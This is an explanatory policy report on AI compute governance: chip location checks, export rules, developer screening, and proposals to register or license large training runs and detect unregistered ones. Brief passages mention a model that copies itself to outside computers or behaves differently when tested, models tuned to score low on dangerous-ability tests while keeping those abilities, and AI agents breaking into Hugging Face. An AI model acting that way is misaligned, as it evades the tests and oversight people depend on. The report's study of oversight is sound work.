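Customer records can't show whether a chip is still in the building, but a location check can limit how far away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres of cable away.

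A server in Singapore could use this method to confirm that a chip was near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply by fibre, so its reply could not arrive in 5 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A chip that stops answering may be in a smuggler's warehouse or switched off. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in another device near the server.

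Congress has considered making such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. In November 2026 lawmakers were trying to put parts of this and three other chip bills into the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

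One privacy objection is that regular checks could reveal how many chips a company has and when it moves them, which competitors and foreign governments would like to know. BIS needs much less information, and could ask a trusted intermediary only whether each chip was still in the approved country.

The cost is harder to estimate. Someone has to run servers near every approved region, update the chips' software and investigate chips that don't respond. If 1% of a million chips failed a check each month, investigators would have 10,000 cases a month, most of them probably innocent. A small agency would need to concentrate on sites where hundreds of chips failed at the same time.

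Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 it argued that building "kill switches" or secret access into chips would give hackers a way in. Chinese officials had summoned the company a few days earlier over alleged security risks in another of its chips, so it also had sales to protect. The argument is much stronger against a remote off switch than against a location check based on timed replies, which doesn't require control of the chip. Even so, any software that answers outside messages can contain flaws, and foreign buyers may not believe that it only checks location.

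A location check would help most with smuggling, which investigators suspect in the Megaspeed case. It wouldn't have detected the rentals in Malaysia and Singapore, because those chips were where they were supposed to be.

### When the developer does the screening

Someone who wants an AI model's help with a cyberattack doesn't need to rent chips if the developer offers the model online. Some developers therefore screen users of their most dangerous tools, much as DNA companies screen buyers. OpenAI, for example, checks users' identities and restricts access to the strongest cyber tools of its GPT-6 Astra model. A security company testing its own network and a criminal attacking it may ask for the same help, so the developer needs to know who is asking as well as what they want.

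Like the FBI's checks on pathogen researchers, identity checks can miss a qualified person with bad intentions. An approved user can also share an account or have it stolen, so the developer has to keep monitoring how people use the tools after granting access.

If BIS refuses a company a licence, the company can respond before the refusal becomes final and then appeal to a more senior Commerce official, although the courts have very little power to intervene. A company on the Entity List can ask a committee of officials from several departments to remove it. A user whom an AI developer turns away has no equivalent public body to appeal to, because no licensing authority made the decision, and the developer can choose whether to reconsider. The lack of an appeal could be a serious problem for a small security firm if its larger competitors had access to a much better tool.

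Outsiders can check very little of either system. Most of what they know about BIS's approvals of Chinese buyers comes from a New York Times investigation in early November 2026 and the records that a committee chairman released 12 days later. Researchers can test whether the public version of a developer's model refuses dangerous requests, but they can't tell how many people applied for the restricted version or whether the developer approved the wrong ones. Developers could publish the number of applications, refusals and withdrawn accounts without naming anyone, as the American pathogen programme does. An authority could also send developers test applications from invented customers, much as NIST plans to send test orders to DNA companies.

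## Proposals to register or license large AI training runs, and how unregistered ones could be found

New York will list AI companies, the EU collects notifications about models, China reviews services offered to the public, and American export controls apply to chips. None of these laws gives an authority a full list of the large training runs in its country. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to create such a list. They disagree mainly about whether developers should need permission as well as having to register, and whether to regulate the model or the company.

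### From a simple register to a licence

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) makes the simplest proposal. Anyone who developed a model at least slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would confidentially describe its size, training methods, training data and known abilities to the government. Developers would not have to hand over the model or the data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

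Hadfield and colleagues expected the register to separate careful developers from those with something to hide, whom the police could then examine more closely. That works only if officials can find developers who don't register, and the proposal doesn't specify how. According to openparliament.ca, Hadfield later told Canadian members of parliament that President Biden's executive order, since revoked, had "partially adopted" the idea.

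The 2024 plan by McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues fills in many of the details. Developers would register a model before deploying it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Each entry would list the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training compute, the source of the data, the hardware, the security measures and any test results. To save paperwork, developers could group related models into a family and keep full details only for the most capable.

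McKernon and colleagues left out licences because they thought AI safety tests in 2024 were too immature for officials to enforce standards with confidence, and that a light register would let governments learn first. But developers would not have to register a model until they deployed it, so a company could train one and use it internally for a year without registering it. No country seems to have adopted the whole plan, though the EU's notification duty is fairly close to it and starts earlier.

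Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the riskiest models might need a licence. The 24 authors included Hadfield and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all of them endorsed every claim. They suggested a licence to deploy a model widely and perhaps another to develop it. A deployment licence could come too late, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally, and some models never reach the public. A development licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023, and wanted it only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder rules seemed inadequate.

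The same year, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework, described by Guha and colleagues, under which an independent body would have registered, licensed and audited developers of advanced models. Congress didn't enact it. The Senate talks in 2026 about blocking unsafe models are its closest successor.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a much more detailed procedure, which borrows from the way American officials approve new types of aircraft:

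1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release. The developer plans experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
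4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets out how the developer may deploy it and what safety work must continue.

Suppose a model is required not to copy itself to outside computers. The developer might give it the means to do so in a sealed test network and observe it over thousands of trials. Even if it never tries to copy itself, it might behave differently outside the test. Aircraft engineers have had decades to agree on how to test a wing, but AI researchers are still working out which tests to trust. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments among its five main challenges. Another is that a developer could use an unapproved model inside the company.

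The campaign group ControlAI wants Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies advanced models, to become a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, and another for any data centre that could perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. Building an application on a licensed model would require a third licence, which would be approved automatically if the application didn't make the model much more capable. Parliament doesn't appear to have passed such a law.

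ControlAI's two thresholds are poorly matched. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can in theory perform 10^17 FLOP per second. At a realistic 40% of that speed, they would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The data-centre licence would therefore cover many sites that could not carry out a large training run alone. A low threshold makes it harder to divide a run among small sites, but the regulator would have to spend much of its time on sites that pose little danger.

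### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would choose whom to regulate based on the company. They compare AI with finance, where regulators supervise the bank because its mistakes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Drugs rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve each product.

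An AI developer could cause harm by failing to guard a secret algorithm, by hiring a saboteur or by connecting several fairly harmless models into a dangerous system. A rule based on the size of a single model would miss all three. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a sample clause that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they leave open whether the company's duties should be light or heavy.

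The clause would cover a start-up that spent $1.5 billion on research and earned nothing, but New York's revenue threshold would exempt it. Spending seems the better measure, because a company can build a dangerous model long before it has many customers.

### What each kind of entry would show

| What goes on the register | What officials would learn | When | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
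| Developer | Owners, contacts and perhaps research spending | Usually once a year | Tax officials and financial auditors |
| Training run | Planned compute, place and timetable | Before or during training | The data-centre operator, or inspectors with access to its logs |
| Model | Size, training compute, abilities and safeguards | Usually just before release | Outside testers for abilities; inspectors with training logs for compute |
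| Data centre | Owner, location, chips and power supply | Before it opens | The power company, planning officials and visitors |
| Chip | Maker, buyer and perhaps location | From the first sale | The maker, the buyer and location checks |

A register of developers is the easiest to compile and check, but it doesn't show what they are building. A register of training runs shows much more, and early enough for officials to act, but it is the hardest to verify because a run may last only a few months and leaves no physical structure behind.

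Data centres are also worth listing because they take years to build and are difficult to move. If officials know about every large site, they can ask each operator which registered run, if any, is using it. A chip register would help them check the answer. Keeping both records would take more staff than keeping a list of companies, but officials wouldn't have to rely on the developer for all their information.

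### How visible is a large run?

An H100-class chip can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so one chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. The number of chips needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP is

10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000.

At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts (MW). A run of 10^25 FLOP would need a tenth as many chips and a tenth of the power.

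These figures are lower for newer chips. Nvidia's B200 can in theory perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to 9 × 10^14 at the same 40% efficiency. It can work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but adequate for some training. The table assumes a 90-day run and 2 kW for each B200.

| Chip | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
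|---|---|---|
| H100 class | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 32,000 chips, 45 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 1,400 chips, 2.9 MW | 14,000 chips, 29 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 700 chips, 1.4 MW | 7,000 chips, 14 MW |

Better algorithms have a similar effect. If a developer could get the same abilities from half the compute, the 14 MW run would need only 7 MW. If it also took six months instead of three, it would need about 3.6 MW. Half of the sites in the EU's data-centre database have less than 1.3 MW of computing equipment, so a 45 MW run would stand out among them, while a 3.6 MW run would look fairly ordinary.

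The largest training runs won't necessarily become harder to detect, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to train larger models. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that training compute had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. A run of 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision would need about 143,000 B200 chips and 290 MW of power. Officials should therefore have little trouble finding the leading developers' largest runs. Developers a few years behind will be harder to find, because they can reproduce the dangerous abilities of earlier models at much smaller sites.

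By the same arithmetic, the cancelled American rule had a gap. Its reporting threshold for clusters was 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, but a cluster of 32,000 could complete a reportable run in 90 days. To cover a cluster of that size, the threshold would have to be about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

A trigger based only on spending also leaves a gap. Renting 32,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $173 million, assuming $2.50 an hour per chip. A developer could pay for several such runs a year and still spend less than $1 billion. A law could close both gaps by covering anyone who passes either the compute or the spending threshold.

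### Looking for a run that nobody registered

To find an unregistered run, officials need evidence that the developer doesn't control. When the Commerce Department asked for comments on its reporting rule, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed a register of large chip clusters, backed by separate reports from chip makers, cloud companies and data centres (Chaudhry, 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*).

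Chip sales show who has the means to train a large model. If a maker reports selling 40,000 chips to a company whose registered data centres hold only 28,000, officials can ask about the other 12,000, which may be in a warehouse, on order for a new building or at an unregistered site. Under Chaudhry's plan, owners would also report large resales so that officials could trace chips beyond the first buyer. Sales records would still omit chips bought before reporting began. They would also omit chips that a company such as Google designs for its own data centres, unless the law covered those too.

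Cloud companies know which customers rent thousands of chips at once, and for how long. Chaudhry wanted them to check the identity and intended use of large domestic customers, while the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered only foreign ones. Cloud companies could also look for a sudden jump in use. Traditional training keeps chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand for a chatbot usually falls when its customers are asleep. However, some newer training methods make a model generate millions of practice answers, which can look much like serving customers. Reporting by cloud companies would also miss developers that train models in their own data centres.

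Power records can reveal a 45 MW site that officials didn't know about, but as with cryptocurrency mines, they can't show what the processors are doing. Satellite images can't show this either, but an analyst can use them to estimate how much power a new site could use, based on its building, cooling equipment and grid connection. An unregistered run inside an existing 300 MW data centre would not change anything visible in the images. They are most useful for finding sites missing from a data-centre register, and for checking whether a site is larger than its owner claims.

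Staff are more likely to know what a run is for. Chaudhry wants safe ways for employees to report problems to the government, as do Anderljung and colleagues. If 50 people knew about an unregistered run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. Real employees' decisions aren't independent, because many of them may be loyal to the company, own valuable shares in it and fear dismissal. They may also not know that the company failed to register the run.

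An on-site inspection can settle many doubts that other evidence raises. Inspectors could compare the operator's job records with electricity meter readings, count chips and interview engineers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest giving regulators the power to make such visits. Inspectors who arrived after the run had finished would learn much less unless the operator had been required to keep its logs.

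Chips could eventually keep some of those logs themselves. Chaudhry describes features that would record how a chip had operated, in addition to checks on its location. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and an unregistered run uses 32,000 of them. If inspectors read the logs of 100 chips chosen at random, they would have a 96% chance of picking at least one used in the run. If the run used 3,200 chips, they would have to read about 935 logs for a 95% chance. This would work only if inspectors had a complete list of chips, owners couldn't alter the logs, and the logs showed whether a chip had been training a model or doing other work.

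Chaudhry argues for these checks but gives no measured error rates. *Certified Safe* also identified better ways to track and detect the use of compute as one of three urgent needs in 2024. As with DNA orders, most alarms would probably be false, because unregistered runs should be rare. If five of 1,000 sites large enough for a run were hiding one, a check that catches 90% of hidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites would flag four or five of the sites hiding runs and about 50 innocent ones. Only about one in 12 flagged sites would be hiding a run.

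A second check with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first's. About four sites with unregistered runs and two or three without them would fail both checks. Power records and satellite images aren't very independent, because both mainly measure the size of a site. A report from an employee combined with an unexplained chip purchase would be much stronger evidence. An authority could measure the error rates by asking some cooperative companies to carry out secret test runs and counting how many its analysts find.

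### What counts as training?

Finding unregistered runs also requires a definition of which runs should be registered. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, but the governor vetoed it. Critics had pointed out that compute gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary models. The bill's supporters had added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million, to reduce this problem.

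A threshold can also miss dangerous models from the start. In September 2024, around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when given more time to reason. A small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Nearly all the other leading developers soon copied the approach. A buyer with enough chips can now get better results from a modest model by letting it reason for longer or by running hundreds of copies together.

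If lawmakers counted the compute a model uses after its release, the total would depend more on the model's popularity than on its danger. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, which is a word or part of one. If customers generated 10 trillion tokens a day, the model would use 10^26 FLOP every 50 days, even if they used it only for harmless tasks such as finding recipes and planning holidays.

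Later stages of training raise similar questions. When governments first chose compute thresholds, developers used about 99% of a model's training compute to teach it to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates from 2025 that later stages had grown to between 10% and 20%. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the first stage and 1.5 × 10^25 for later ones uses 9.5 × 10^25 in total, just under a threshold of 10^26. If it also uses 10^25 FLOP to generate artificial training data, it has to register only if the law counts that work. The same question applies to failed runs and experiments, and states could answer it differently.

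A register of training runs needs entries before each run starts, so it cannot rely on tests for dangerous abilities, which can't be done until the model exists. Officials might still prefer to test models directly, but Guha and colleagues warn that a developer could adjust a model to score low on a test while keeping the abilities, and that other models score high only because the questions were in their training data. A company that had to register only after finding a dangerous ability would also have a reason not to look for one.

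Compute is still a useful first filter because developers have to estimate it to book the chips. But it doesn't measure danger accurately, so the authority also needs the power to add smaller models that turn out to be unusually capable, as the European Commission already can. The authority would have to revise the compute threshold regularly. If it can't do that quickly, a threshold based on spending is likely to stay useful for longer.

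### Secrets, small companies and expertise

A detailed register would be an attractive target for spies. McKernon and colleagues worry that it could reveal where the chips are, who has access to a model and which tests have exposed dangerous abilities. Details of a rival's training methods might also encourage companies to race. McKernon and colleagues would let the public check whether a developer had registered a particular model, but keep everything else confidential.

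This gives customers what they need, but it makes outside scrutiny harder. A journalist can search for a model that is on sale, but wouldn't know what name to search for if the company had never released the model. Officials could publish the number of registered runs each year and their total compute without identifying anyone, and researchers could compare that total with chip sales. Collecting less information, for example by leaving out training recipes, also limits what a spy could steal from the register.

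Licences can also cost enough to keep small companies out. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to the American market at $985 million. But they also cite research showing that licensing improved the quality of some previously unregulated health services.

For AI, the effect of licensing depends a lot on the threshold. A $5 million application cost would add about 3% to the cost of the $173 million run above, but it would end a university's $1 million project. A low threshold could also overwhelm the authority, since the website Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 models in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. A high threshold is simpler, but even a large start-up may lose a lot of money if it has to keep 32,000 rented chips idle while it waits for permission. At $2.50 an hour per chip, a month's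 delay would cost about $58 million.

Developers also change their models often, and each change could in principle require a new licence. For medical devices that use AI, American regulators have tried to solve this by approving a plan for certain future changes along with the device. Guha and colleagues doubt that this would work for general models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Officials who want to review every significant update will need either a large staff or a narrow definition of "significant".

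Governments have trouble hiring people with the right skills, and officials who don't understand a model may accept what its developer tells them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that regulators begin with broad duties, such as keeping models secure, and closely supervise how each company meets them. It argues that officials can judge a company's methods more easily than they can invent detailed rules for a new technology. They could write stricter rules as they learned more. However, broad duties cost more to enforce and leave companies less certain about what the law requires.

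A simple register requires the least expertise and can still improve behaviour. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that American hedge funds misreported less after registration became compulsory. They suggest that developers could also register their safety tests in advance, including the data and scoring method, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. This would make it harder for a company to publish only the tests it passed.

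### Could existing law do the job?

Some critics would prefer no special system. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that people have greeted inventions since the printing press with excitement, then fear, then hasty laws. Dickinson also argues that legislators can't predict how a new technology will develop, that large companies influence the rules, and that agencies are slow to update them. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, which already prohibits fraud and lets victims sue for harm, and would let judges adapt it case by case.

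This is a good argument against detailed rules for problems that may never arise. The history of compute thresholds gives it some support, since researchers began to criticise them as outdated within about a year. General law also has the advantage of applying to small models as well as large ones.

Legal liability works much less well for very large or irreversible harm. A court can order compensation only after the damage, and, as with fines, the threat is weaker if the company can't pay. If an accident caused $50 billion of damage and the developer had assets of $2 billion, the victims would recover at most 4% of their losses from it. Compulsory insurance might help, but an insurer would want much the same information about a training run as a regulator.

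Guha and colleagues make a narrower objection, that AI rules may regulate the wrong thing. In 2023 they doubted that registering language models would do much to prevent biological weapons, since people could find similar information on Wikipedia, and suggested controlling laboratories and materials instead. Models have become far more capable since then, so the comparison with Wikipedia is weaker now. The advice about materials is still sound, and Anderljung and colleagues also support screening DNA orders. But some other dangers, such as the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, involve no supplier that could screen orders in this way. Officials may then be able to intervene early only through the developer or the data centre.

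A register can complement general law. McKernon and colleagues compare it to company registration, which gives anyone with a legal claim a named person to serve papers on. Someone harmed by an AI system may not know which model it used, who trained it or whether the developer had seen the problem in tests. A dated register entry could identify the model and its developer, and give a court a starting point for finding out what the developer had seen.
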